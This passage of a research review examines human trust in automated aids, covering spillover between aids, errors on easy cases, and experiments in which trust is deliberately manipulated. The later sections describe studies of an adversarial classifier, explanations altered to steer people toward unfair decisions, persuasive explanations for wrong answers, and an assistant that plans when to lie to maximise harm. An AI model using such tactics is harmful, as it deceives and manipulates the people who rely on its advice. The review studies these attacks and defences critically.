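| Robots of different types | 7.34 | 6.64 |
| Two students | 6.65 | 7.21 |

Trust in the good robot fell by about the same amount whether or not the poor robot resembled it, but the drop was statistically significant only when the two robots differed. Trust in the good student rose, though not significantly, perhaps because a less accurate teammate made that student look better. Each average comes from about 33 people or fewer. Reliance on the good aid fell by 1 to 3 points in all three conditions, so similarity made little difference to how much people relied on it.

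Lopez and colleagues describe a similar result from Kluck and colleagues, who gave participants four drones. Some participants had identical drones and others had drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, but spillover occurred in both groups. Lopez and colleagues suspected that people still saw the varied drones as four of the same thing, so they gave each aid its own name and voice.

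The 82 participants, all students, used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms. They could adjust each room by hand or leave it to a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a separate assistant for each room. Every room worked perfectly for 12 trials. Then the living-room lights became 60% reliable for 48 trials while the other rooms stayed perfect. The table gives trust on a scale from 0 to 100 and the share of trials on which participants used the assistant, averaged over the three rooms that stayed perfect.

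| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust, other rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Use, living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Use, other rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust in the fault-free rooms did not change significantly, as component-specific trust predicts. With one voice, it rose by about 20 points. Lopez and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust because a fault in one room coincided with changes in trust in the others. But if trust were system-wide, it should have fallen in the fault-free rooms.

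They acknowledge that participants may just have been learning how good the fault-free rooms were. Trust had averaged under 50 while everything worked perfectly, so it could still rise considerably. No group kept four fault-free rooms throughout, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the living-room fault from that of further practice. Average use differed with the number of voices, but not significantly.

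The experiment therefore does not show that separate voices prevent harmful spillover, because no harmful spillover occurred with a single voice. One reason may be that the assistant announced every failure and named the room. A cockpit light that gives a false alarm provides no such help in locating the fault.

### A human and an automated adviser

A mine-detection experiment from 2023 used two very different advisers, a machine and a person. Fifty psychology students examined sonar images of the seabed with help from an automated aid and a "co-commander" in the next room. The co-commander was really a member of the research team, and a program supplied the recommendations. For each of 340 images, the students gave an answer, saw both recommendations and then gave a final answer.

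The automated aid was wrong on 30.6% of trials in both groups. For one group, it gave false alarms on 25% of trials and missed mines on 5.6%, and for the other group these figures were reversed. In both groups, the co-commander gave false alarms on 13.5% of trials and missed mines on another 13.5%. This is the fixed-companion design, except that the experimenters varied the type of the aid's errors rather than their number.

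The students rated their trust in each adviser and their self-confidence before the main task and after each of its three blocks. Trust in the automated aid declined about equally in both groups. The group whose aid gave fewer false alarms trusted the co-commander more, although the co-commander performed identically for everyone. Self-confidence rose only in that group.

False alarms may have lowered students' trust in their human teammate, the co-commander, instead of in the aid that gave them. The experimenters lean towards another explanation, that misses raised trust in the co-commander. The aid with fewer false alarms also missed more mines, and a student who saw the co-commander point to a spot that the aid had ignored may have thought better of the co-commander by comparison. No group had an accurate aid or one with balanced errors, so the data are not enough to tell whether one group's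 trust was raised or the other's lowered.

The finding about the co-commander is also statistically fragile (*p* = 0.049). The comparison uses the average of all four ratings, including the one that students gave before the aid had made any errors. If those errors caused the difference, it should have grown during the task, but the change over time did not differ significantly between the groups. The result for self-confidence is stronger because the groups did diverge over time, though all of these measures are ratings rather than behaviour.

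### When spillover is reasonable

It is sometimes reasonable to doubt a sound aid after another aid errs. Suppose the ice and fuel lights run on the same software, and the pilot thinks there is a 10% chance that it is defective. Defective software makes each light wrong 40% of the time, and sound software 5% of the time. Before seeing any errors, the pilot should expect the fuel light to be wrong 8.5% of the time. A single error by the ice light raises the probability of a defect to 47%, and the fuel light's expected error rate to 21%. If the lights have separate software and nothing else in common, the fuel light's expected error rate should stay at 8.5%.

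The pilot should also consider the fuel light's own record. If its next ten signals are all correct, its expected error rate falls to about 5%, even with shared software. Spillover is therefore easier to justify when people know little about the working aid than after they have watched it work many times.

An operator may also have good reason to stop using working aids that they don't doubt. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only when all its subsystems work. Shutting down the whole plant after one subsystem fails would be the right decision, but in the data it would look like system-wide trust.

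Few of these experiments told participants anything about common causes. Ross came closest, by telling people with matching robots that the two used similar algorithms and came from the same company. These people had more reason to generalize from one robot to the other than people with different robots did, but there was no clear sign that they generalized more. Either they paid little attention to this information or 60 clips of direct experience outweighed it.

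Evidence from imagined failures is the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the failure. Those who imagined the failure reported less trust in the masks and in other equipment, such as the autopilot and landing gear. A second survey of 120 people used a faulty low-fuel light in a rental car and found the same pattern. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* reports that trust in most of the other aircraft devices fell nearly as much as trust in the one that failed.

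Rice and colleagues regard this as strong support for system-wide trust, and the effects were large. But the participants knew nothing about the other devices' reliability, and nobody told them that the failure had an isolated cause. A faulty fuel light in a rental car is some evidence that the company neglects maintenance, which the brakes also depend on. People who trust those brakes less may be making a sensible inference from the only information they have.

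## Errors on cases that people find easy

People seem to trust and rely on an automated aid less when it errs on cases they could easily have got right themselves. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found this in 2006 in two target-detection experiments. In the first, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it gave false alarms or missed targets, either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult trials. In both experiments, participants whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less, and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, than participants whose aid failed only on difficult ones. They were also more willing to report a target, and they performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

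In the first experiment, the aid that missed easy targets missed none of the difficult ones, so participants would have done well to ignore it on easy trials and follow it on difficult ones. Instead, they generalised from its failures on easy trials and relied on it less on difficult trials, where it was most useful. Something similar happened from one clip to the next in Ross's building-search experiment.

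There are two possible reasons for the extra harm. People may give an error on an easy case more weight because they think an aid that fails on something so simple must be poor. Or they may notice easy errors more often, because on a difficult trial they can't tell that the aid is wrong. Telling people about every error should remove the difference if noticing is the whole explanation, but not if people also weigh easy errors more heavily.

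### Trust after each answer

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle tracked trust from one trial to the next. Their 75 participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures, chose the one they remembered and rated their confidence. An aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time then recommended one of the pictures, and participants made a final choice. They learned whether that choice was correct and then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

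The table gives the average change in trust from the previous trial. It leaves out two combinations that hardly ever occurred, in which the participant's final answer matched neither their own first answer nor the aid's.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
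| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

After wrong advice, trust in the aid fell by 5.0 points when participants gave up a right answer to follow it and by 3.7 points when they kept their right answer. The advice was equally wrong in both cases, so participants judged the aid partly by the outcome. To test whether being right at first also mattered, Yang and colleagues compared trials on which both the advice and the final answer were wrong. Trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant's first answer had been right and by 4.2 points if not, but this difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.07).

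The effect was clearer for good advice. When participants followed it and got the final answer right, their trust rose by 1.9 points if their own first answer had been wrong and by 1.2 points if it had been right.

These results only weakly support the idea that errors on easy cases reduce trust more than errors on hard ones. When the aid is wrong on an easy case, people usually have the right answer already and keep it, and this combination reduces trust the least. A wrong recommendation on a hard case is more likely to leave them with a wrong final answer, which reduces trust more. So if people learn the outcome of every case, errors on hard cases may reduce trust at least as much as errors on easy ones.

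A correct first answer also doesn't reliably show that a trial was easy, because someone guessing between two pictures is right half the time. Participants' confidence ratings would have been a better measure, but the comparisons of trust use only whether the answers were correct. Participants were not randomly assigned to give up a correct answer, and those who did may have trusted the aid more to begin with and so had more trust to lose.

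An exploratory analysis in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that when people trusted an AI system and it did worse than they would have done alone, their trust fell on the next task and their errors grew. This is consistent with the outcome effect. Once people can see the results, their trust may depend on whether the advice harmed them rather than on whether they found the case easy.

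### Attacks on a bird classifier

An attacker can choose which cases an aid gets wrong. In an adversarial attack on an image classifier, the attacker alters a picture so slightly that people don't see the change, but the classifier mislabels it. Researchers have mostly studied how these attacks affect the classifier. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with the people involved.

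In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks reduce people's trust in an aid more when the attacks target cases that people feel sure about. The aid was an image classifier that sorted photographs of birds into nine categories, such as sparrow and gull, and was right on 96% of test photographs.

To identify photographs that people find easy, the experimenters asked 179 people to label 20 each without help. They used the share who gave the most common answer to stand in for confidence, and trained a second model to predict from a photograph whether this share would be above or below the median. The model was right 87% of the time. Their "high-confidence" cases are therefore photographs on which people tend to agree. These are probably close to the cases people find easy, but nobody in the main experiment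 said how sure they were.

The main experiment had 225 online participants, each of whom labelled 26 photographs. They gave their own answer, saw the classifier's label and then gave a final answer. Lu and colleagues attacked five of the first 16 photographs and varied the attacks in two ways:

- **Which photographs:** the five came from the whole set at random, or were the five that the second model rated most likely to be high-confidence.
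- **Which wrong label:** the attack produced a wrong label chosen at random, or the label that the classifier's internal measure of similarity made the least likely.

Crossing the two factors gave four groups. The last ten photographs were the same for everyone, and the classifier labelled all of them correctly. In the pilot, between 33% and 67% of people had given the most common answer for each of these photographs, so an aid might well change somebody's mind about them.

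On these ten photographs, participants agreed with the classifier less often if the earlier attacks had hit high-confidence cases (*p* = 0.031). The difference accounted for about 2% of the variance in the agreement fraction (η² = 0.021), which corresponds to roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Trust at the end was also lower, but the difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.07, η² = 0.015). The switch fraction did not differ significantly. In a survey after the first 16 photographs, participants who had seen attacks on high-confidence cases tended to rate the classifier as less reliable, competent and understandable, and to have less faith in it. The choice of wrong label had no clear effect on any of these measures.

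If one group happened to know more about birds, its agreement fraction would be higher for that reason alone. The switch fraction avoids this problem, but it uses perhaps half of the ten photographs for each participant, so it is noisy. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that the groups were equally willing to switch. With an effect this small, a convincing replication would need a larger sample.

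Half of the first 16 photographs were high-confidence, so random attacks hit two or three of these on average. The experiment therefore compared five easy errors with a mixture of easy and hard errors, which probably made the difference between the groups smaller than a comparison of easy with hard errors would have. Every group experienced five attacks, so the experiment also cannot show how much the attacks reduced reliance compared with no attacks.

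Lu and colleagues suspect that the choice of wrong label made no difference because the classifier's measure of similarity differs from people's. Two birds that are far apart in the network's internal representation may look very similar to someone who is not a birdwatcher. This is plausible, and it means the experiment did not really test whether more absurd errors do more harm.

They also built a model that estimates a person's hidden trust from behaviour, much as Li, Lu and Yin (2023) did in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. The model uses this estimate to decide when an attack is worthwhile. These attacks are meant to drive people away from a good aid, whereas an attacker who wants people to accept wrong advice has to preserve their trust.

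### What the errors should have told participants

To decide whether people overreact to easy errors, we need to know what a reasonable reaction would be. Suppose a participant begins with no idea how good the classifier is and regards every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This is called a uniform prior. After *c* correct answers in *n* cases, the expected accuracy on the next case is

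(*c* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If the classifier was right on all 11 unattacked photographs, the participant saw 11 correct and 5 wrong answers. The expected accuracy is then 12/18, or 67%, whichever five photographs the classifier got wrong, so on this benchmark the two kinds of attack should have had the same effect.

The benchmark also suggests that most participants had good reason to follow the classifier afterwards when they disagreed with it, unless they knew more about birds than the average person. On each of the last ten photographs, no more than 67% of people in the pilot had given the same answer, so at most 67% can have been right. Even after five errors, the classifier looked at least as good as a typical person working alone.

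But the benchmark treats all photographs alike, even though the difficulty of a failed case is sometimes informative. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) explains when it is. In its "Ability Model", which follows the theory behind standardised school tests, an agent has one level of ability and each task has one level of difficulty. Failing an easy task is then stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and passing a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than passing an easy one.

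To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that an aid is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that half of its cases are easy for people.

| | Strong aid | Weak aid |
|---|---|---|
| Right on easy cases | 98% | 80% |
| Right on hard cases | 80% | 50% |
| Right overall | 89% | 65% |

A weak aid is ten times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy case (20% against 2%), but only two and a half times as likely to fail a hard one (50% against 20%). One easy failure therefore raises the probability that the aid is weak from 50% to 91% and lowers its expected accuracy from 77% to 67%. One hard failure raises the probability to 71% and lowers the expected accuracy to 72%. The easy failure lowers expected accuracy about twice as much, so an operator who reacts to it about twice as strongly is reasoning correctly.

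This works only if the cases that people find hard are also hard for the aid. Dreyfuss and Raux call the assumption that they are "human projection", and write the difficulty that a person expects an AI system to have as

perceived difficulty = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × difficulty for the AI

where *λ* runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (the person judges the system entirely as if it were human). They checked the assumption by giving 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for people, but failed around 20% whether people found the problems easy or hard. An easy failure by that system was no worse a sign than a hard one. Later models may have a different pattern of errors, so this is evidence about when the extra weight is a mistake, not about how AI systems fail in general.

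Participants were wrong to give extra weight to the bird classifier's errors on easy photographs, though they had no way to know it. The attacker chose which photographs failed, so the failures did not show how well the classifier handled ordinary photographs.

### Noticing or weighting?

Lu and colleagues do not mention telling participants whether an answer was right. Without such feedback, participants could recognise an error only if they knew the bird, and people are far more likely to know a bird whose identity most people agree on.

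Noticing alone could produce the result. Suppose participants spot 90% of errors on easy photographs and 40% of errors on hard ones, and give every error they spot the same weight. After five easy errors, they will have noticed 4.5 on average, and the formula gives an expected accuracy of 69%. Random attacks hit 2.5 easy and 2.5 hard photographs on average, of which they will have noticed 3.25, for an expected accuracy of 76%. (These figures ignore correct labels that participants mistake for errors.)

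A text-classification experiment makes it plausible that errors on easy cases matter partly because people notice them. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed each of 225 people the output of one of five invented classifiers, which sorted shoppers' sentences by whether they described a laptop or a jacket. Three of the classifiers were right on 73% of sentences. One of these made its mistakes on easy sentences, such as a request for pockets and a hood, one on difficult sentences, and one on impossible sentences, which fit both products equally well. Participants' estimates of the classifier's accuracy were lowest when the errors were on easy sentences and highest when they were on impossible ones.

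Papenmeier and colleagues had predicted this order because they expected people to notice fewer errors as sentences became harder. People can't see that a label is wrong if the sentence could describe either product. Participants also rated a perfect classifier as less accurate when its sentences included difficult and impossible ones than when all of them were easy. That classifier made no errors, so participants must have doubted some of its correct labels. But the other explanation also fits the main comparison, because people who noticed every error and gave more weight to those on easy sentences would have produced the same order. The experiment also measured opinions of the classifier's accuracy, not use of the classifier.

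Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants to predict an agent's performance on one mathematics problem, told them whether it had solved a different problem, and then asked them to predict again. The agent was ChatGPT for 911 participants and a randomly chosen person for 222. Predictions fell more after a failure on a problem that people find easy, and rose more after a success on a hard one. Participants did not have to notice the errors themselves, so this is good evidence that people give more weight to errors on easy problems, at least in what they believe.

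Their second study measured behaviour as well. It used a parenting website's chatbot, which sometimes misunderstood questions. Dreyfuss and Raux drew on real conversations to make pairs of answers to the same question. Other parents judged the two answers equally useless, but one was a more understandable mistake. For instance, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or on baby food. About 450 parents saw the understandable errors and about 450 saw the odd ones.

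Odd errors reduced belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than understandable errors did, and trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of parents who had seen odd errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others (*p* = 0.005). Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use the chatbot, or about 6 and 15 people. That difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.045).

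This study kept the question the same and varied how strange the answer was, so it is not quite a study of easy cases. But because the researchers chose the odd answers by asking people, it tests what the bird experiment's "least likely" labels could not. Errors that look strange to people seem to put them off more, even when those errors are no less useful.

### When everybody sees the errors

The preregistered experiment in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing easy errors that everyone can see. Its 577 American participants watched a tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. They predicted whether each attempt would succeed, then saw the result. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. At the end of this phase,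 participants saw a summary with the percentage of errors.

Participants then bid for use of the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned $0.50. The computer drew a random price, and those who had bid at least that much bought use of the tool at that price. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what using the tool is worth, so the bids measure reliance with real money at stake.

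The mean bid for the tool fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It differed little between errors on easy diagrams ($0.23) and errors on hard ones ($0.25, *p* = 0.161). The data are compatible with no effect of difficulty, but also with an effect of about 3 cents, which is as much as two additional errors lowered the bid.

Participants' bids also varied less with the number of errors than the benchmark implies they should. With a uniform prior, one, three and five errors in ten give expected accuracies of 83%, 67% and 50%. A participant who cared only about average winnings would bid about $0.42, $0.33 and $0.25, a range of 17 cents, but the actual range was 6 cents. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's. Still, if people barely distinguish one error from three, a modest difference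 in how heavily they weigh each error would be hard to detect.

Participants may also have reacted to difficulty in a way that the mean bid doesn't show. The ten diagrams were ordered roughly from simplest to most complex, or the reverse, to make any pattern in the errors easier to see. A participant who learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams could have bid less on those and more on complex ones, leaving the average almost unchanged. That would be sensible, and the opposite of what Madhavan and colleagues observed.

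Opinions moved slightly more than bids. The change in participants' ratings of how much AI helps them was 0.09 points less favorable after easy errors than after hard ones. Anthis and colleagues report this difference as significant (*p* = 0.036), but their test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI did bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. The errors may have influenced them more because they knew less about AI from other sources, but only a new experiment could confirm the subgroup difference.

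The two studies of generative AI can be reconciled by how much participants knew about the aid's performance. Participants in the mathematics experiment learned about one success or failure, so the difficulty of that problem was a large part of what they knew. Those in the diagram experiment saw ten attempts and a percentage, so difficulty added less information. People probably do give easy errors some extra weight, but this seems to matter less once they have a clear count of how often the aid fails. Much of the larger effect in older experiments could therefore be due to people noticing errors more readily on easy cases.

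### A design that would tell

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the difficulty of the failed cases and whether participants learn of every error. The table shows what each explanation predicts for an aid that fails on 5 of 16 cases. The figures are expected accuracies from the same formula. In the first row, people notice 90% of errors on easy cases and 40% of errors on hard ones, unless someone points the errors out. In the second, they notice every error but count each one on an easy case twice.

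| | Easy errors, not told | Hard errors, not told | Easy errors, told | Hard errors, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing only | 69% | 83% | 67% | 67% |
| Weighting only | 52% | 67% | 52% | 67% |

If noticing fully explains the gap, telling people about the errors closes it, mainly by lowering their opinion of the aid that fails on hard cases. If weighting fully explains the gap, telling them does not change it. If the gap shrank but did not close, that would mean both contribute.

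None of these experiments includes all four conditions. Li and colleagues told participants after every decision whether it was right, but the aid's errors were not tied to the difficulty of the cases. Anthis and colleagues propose to vary how easily people can detect the pattern in a tool's errors, for example by linking failures to unusual characters in the diagram's labels. That would test whether predictable errors do less harm, a separate question from whether people notice each error.

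When people are told about the aid's errors, those who followed wrong advice on a hard case also learn that the aid led them to a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this lowers trust further. To avoid this effect, participants should watch the aid work through the first set of cases without giving answers of their own, as in the diagram experiment.

Researchers should measure reliance on the later cases by the switch fraction, separately for easy and hard cases, and use the same cases for every group. Difficulty may affect reliance even when an aid has made no errors. Fan and colleagues report that some earlier studies found more trust on simple tasks, some found more on complex tasks, and several found the least trust on moderately complex tasks.

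Experimenters could also ask participants after each case whether the aid was wrong, to measure directly whether they notice its errors. But the question would make participants look harder for errors, so only some of them should get it.

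## Altered explanations that keep trust in wrong advice

Some attacks aim to keep people following an aid when its advice is wrong, unlike the attacks on the bird classifier. An attacker can leave a wrong answer unchanged and alter its explanation. An attacker can also choose when the aid is right and when it is wrong, so that people still follow it when it errs.

The harm in both cases is overreliance. If trust ratings stay the same after an aid starts giving wrong advice, people have missed something they needed to notice, whereas steady ratings after a pump develops a slight fault may only mean that the operators are coping with it.

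### Trust in right and wrong advice

Suppose an aid advises on 100 cases with two possible answers and is right on 70 of them. One group of people sees ordinary explanations and another sees altered ones. The figures below are invented, and trust is rated on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary explanations | Altered explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in correct advice | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Trust in wrong advice | 3.0 | 4.4 |
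| Average trust over all 100 cases | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Correct advice followed | 63 of 70 | 51 of 70 |
| Wrong advice followed | 6 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Correct final decisions | 87 | 63 |

Average trust is the same in both groups. So is the agreement fraction, because both groups follow the advice on 69 cases. The altered explanations tripled the number of wrong recommendations that people followed, but an experimenter who recorded only these two measures would conclude that the explanations had no effect.

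Separate ratings also allow two comparisons. With altered explanations, people trust wrong advice 0.5 points less than correct advice, and this gap measures how well they tell the two apart. Altering the explanations raises trust in wrong advice from 3.0 to 4.4. Measuring this effect requires presenting the same wrong advice with both altered and unaltered explanations.

### Explanations that steer decisions

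*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) kept the advice constant and changed only the explanations. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. An AI model recommended an answer, and the explanation scored how much each feature of the case, such as a person's age or a word in the text, had contributed to the recommendation. The models were right on 62% to 86% of cases, depending on the task.

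Li and Yin first recorded how 272 people responded to such advice. For each task, they trained a small neural network that correctly predicted 65% to 79% of people's decisions. They then used the network to find feature scores that would push people towards a chosen decision. The altered scores still had to support the model's actual recommendation, so that no explanation contradicted the advice.

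The chosen decisions were unfair. On the income task, for example, the altered scores led people to judge men as high earners and women as low earners. Li and Yin measured unfairness by comparing error rates between groups. If people mistake 40% of low-earning men for high earners but only 20% of low-earning women, the false-positive rates differ by 20 percentage points.

In the main test, 913 people judged 15 cases each, with either altered explanations or one of two standard kinds. The altered explanations significantly widened the difference in false-positive rates on the income and reoffending tasks. On the bias task they widened the difference in false-negative rates, and on the toxicity task the effect was only marginally significant. Participants' trust in the model and their ratings of the explanations' usefulness and transparency did not differ significantly between groups.

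Everyone on a given task saw predictions from the same model, so this is good evidence that explanations alone can change decisions. But the effects were uneven. With four tasks and two measures, there were eight chances to find a difference, and the clear differences were not all on the same measure. The unchanged ratings are also weaker evidence that people can't detect manipulation, because each participant saw only one kind of explanation and had no ordinary one to compare it with.

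Li and Yin also altered explanations to steer people towards the answer that best combined human judgement with the model's. Accuracy rose significantly on three of the four tasks, but people's ratings of the explanations again did not change. The ratings therefore look even less useful, because they were about the same whether the alterations helped or misled people.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

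Li and Yin designed their attack to make decisions unfair, which sometimes required people to follow the model and sometimes to override it. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) looked specifically at trust in wrong advice. They recruited 205 people from an American university and an online marketplace. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics, each with an AI system's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were correct and 30 were wrong.

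A language model wrote the explanations, which varied in form of reasoning, type of evidence, tone and visual format. For instance, an explanation might use an analogy or go step by step, in a neutral, flattering or sympathetic tone. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating. The table leaves out the few ratings with some other reason.

| Main reason for the rating | Share of wrong-answer ratings | Trust in correct answers | Trust in wrong answers |
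|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65% | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Own knowledge | 20% | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Trust in AI | 14% | 3.98 | 4.03 |
| Overall | – | 4.75 | 4.38 |

In Fan and colleagues' study, participants overall trusted wrong answers 0.37 points less than correct ones, a significant difference but a small one given that the answers were false. Fan and colleagues emphasise that people trusted wrong answers almost as much as correct ones, which is true of participants who relied on the explanation, for whom the difference of 0.06 points was not significant.

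Participants sorted themselves into the group that relied on the explanation, which makes the near-equality within that group less surprising. Those who recognised an answer as wrong would probably give their own knowledge as the reason, so the group that credited the explanation would consist largely of people who couldn't check the answer. They had only the explanation to go on, and the experimenters had used the same templates for right and wrong answers. The result still shows that the text gave these people almost no warning of a wrong answer.

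The study does not show how much the persuasive explanations added, because no group saw the same wrong answers without an explanation. Correct answers came with valid explanations and wrong answers with misleading ones, so the answer and the explanation changed together. The study measured the equivalents of the 4.9 and the 4.4 in the invented table, but not the 3.0.

Citations or statistics in an explanation raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone usually worked better than flattery or sympathy. Fan and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations are most persuasive when they resemble expert communication. This is plausible, but their ranking of specific combinations is much less certain. The four properties make 126 combinations, with an average of about 45 ratings of wrong answers each. Explanations with equations or proofs must have had fewer, because the experimenters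 used them only for mathematics and logic. These explanations took all ten of the lowest places in the ranking and five of the ten highest. Small samples often produce extreme averages in both directions, so chance may explain much of the ranking.

Trust in wrong answers averaged 4.73 for hard questions and about 1 point less for easy ones. This fits the idea that people notice errors more readily in easy cases, although the difficulty ratings came from a language model.

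Fan and colleagues also found that younger and less educated participants, and those who already trusted AI highly, were the most vulnerable. Whether the high-trust group was more vulnerable depends on the measure. They rated wrong answers 4.6 on average, slightly higher than participants as a whole did. But they rated correct answers 5.78, a difference of about 1.2 points, which is three times the overall difference. They may follow more wrong advice than others because they follow more advice of every kind, or less because they are better at telling right from wrong. It isn't possible to tell which from the ratings, because participants never had to make a decision of their own.

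Trust fell slightly during the session, from about 4.9 to 4.5. Fan and colleagues also report that trust dropped to nearly 2 after participants had detected ten attacks in a row. But they counted any trust rating of 1 to 3 on a wrong answer as a detection. A participant who rates everything low will therefore produce a long run of "detections" followed by another low rating, even if detecting attacks has no effect on trust.

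Fan and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound on what might happen in more complex settings, where people may be under time pressure. But the estimates could also be too high for those settings. The researchers favoured the attack by discarding the explanations that a language model rated least convincing. Professionals who are accountable for their decisions may also check answers that online participants had little reason to check.

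### An assistant that chooses when to be wrong

An attacker can also preserve reliance without persuasive text, by mixing wrong advice with enough correct advice. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 teams of three students, who answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered alone, saw the assistant's answer and discussed the question. Each student then divided influence points among the three teammates and the assistant. The team's score was the number of points given to members who had answered correctly, so the points measured reliance, not just opinion. Students learned the correct answer at the end of each round.

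For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In each of the other 15 rounds, it chose whether to give a correct or incorrect answer, using a model of how the team's trust would respond. Twelve teams had an assistant with a psychological model of trust, and 13 had one with a neural network that predicted how students would allocate their points.

The psychological model describes trust by a probability distribution whose average, before an adjustment for the number of teammates, is

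(1 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ) / (2 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ + *w*ₓ*n*ₓ)

Here *n*ₛ and *n*ₓ are the numbers of right and wrong answers so far, and *w*ₛ and *w*ₓ are the weights people give to each. With both weights at 1, this is the benchmark formula used for the bird classifier. An assistant that has been right in eight of ten rounds then has an expected trust of 75%, and one more error would lower it to 69%. If the weight on errors is 3 instead, expected trust is 56%, and one more error would lower it to 47%. A wrong answer can therefore hurt the team now but reduces the assistant's influence later, and the assistant planned its answers to do the most damage over several rounds.

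Teams scored lower on average in the last 15 rounds than in the first ten. The drop was significant with the neural network (*p* < 0.01) but not with the psychological model (*p* = 0.12), and the two attacks differed significantly (*p* < 0.05).

Under the more harmful attack, the points on the assistant's chosen answers fell clearly over time. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the students learned to distrust it, but only after it had done significant harm. The students also failed to shift influence towards their most accurate teammate. The attack seems to have exploited people's slowness to react, whereas a persuasive explanation may prevent them from reacting at all.

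It is unclear how much the assistant's planning mattered. No team had an assistant that made the same number of errors at random, which would also have lowered scores. No team kept the ordinary assistant for all 25 rounds, so fatigue or a change in the difficulty of the questions, which the students chose themselves, may have contributed to the lower scores. The two attacks differed both in how they predicted trust and in how they valued wrong answers, so comparing them does not isolate the benefit of a better model.

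Another result suggests that the errors caused some of the damage on their own. Musaffar and colleagues gave the record of each game to four language models from 2024 and early 2025 and had them divide the influence points as the students had. All four scored significantly worse on the attacked rounds. The assistant had chosen its answers based on the students' trust and could not have responded to the language models.

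It is also unclear how accurately such an attack must model trust. In the preprint, the psychological model predicted students' allocations less accurately than assuming that they split their points equally. The later version of *Learning to Lie*, for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports that the psychological model was not much worse than the neural network. Some of the same researchers have since turned to defence. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) studies whether language models can spot a hostile team member.

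### Adapting explanations and pauses to trust

The same knowledge of a person's trust can also help that person. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked members of the public to answer science questions and asked doctors to diagnose patients from descriptions of symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems, answering each before and after seeing the aid's recommendation. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 10.

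The doctors made worse decisions when their trust in the aid was very low or very high. When they initially disagreed with a wrong diagnosis from the aid, they switched to the aid's answer 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% of the time if it was lower. When they initially disagreed with a correct diagnosis, they rejected it 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% of the time otherwise.

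Srinivasan and Thomason therefore changed what the aid displayed according to the participant's last trust rating. When the rating was below 5, the aid added an explanation supporting its recommendation. When the rating was above 8, it added reasons the recommendation might be wrong. Some other participants saw such explanations on every problem, and others saw none. The table gives the reductions relative to participants who saw none, as ranges across two versions of the science task and the diagnosis task.

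| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Error targeted | Underreliance | Overreliance |
| Reduction in that error | 13–31% | 10–23% |
| Reduction in total inappropriate reliance | 9–38% | 19–36% |

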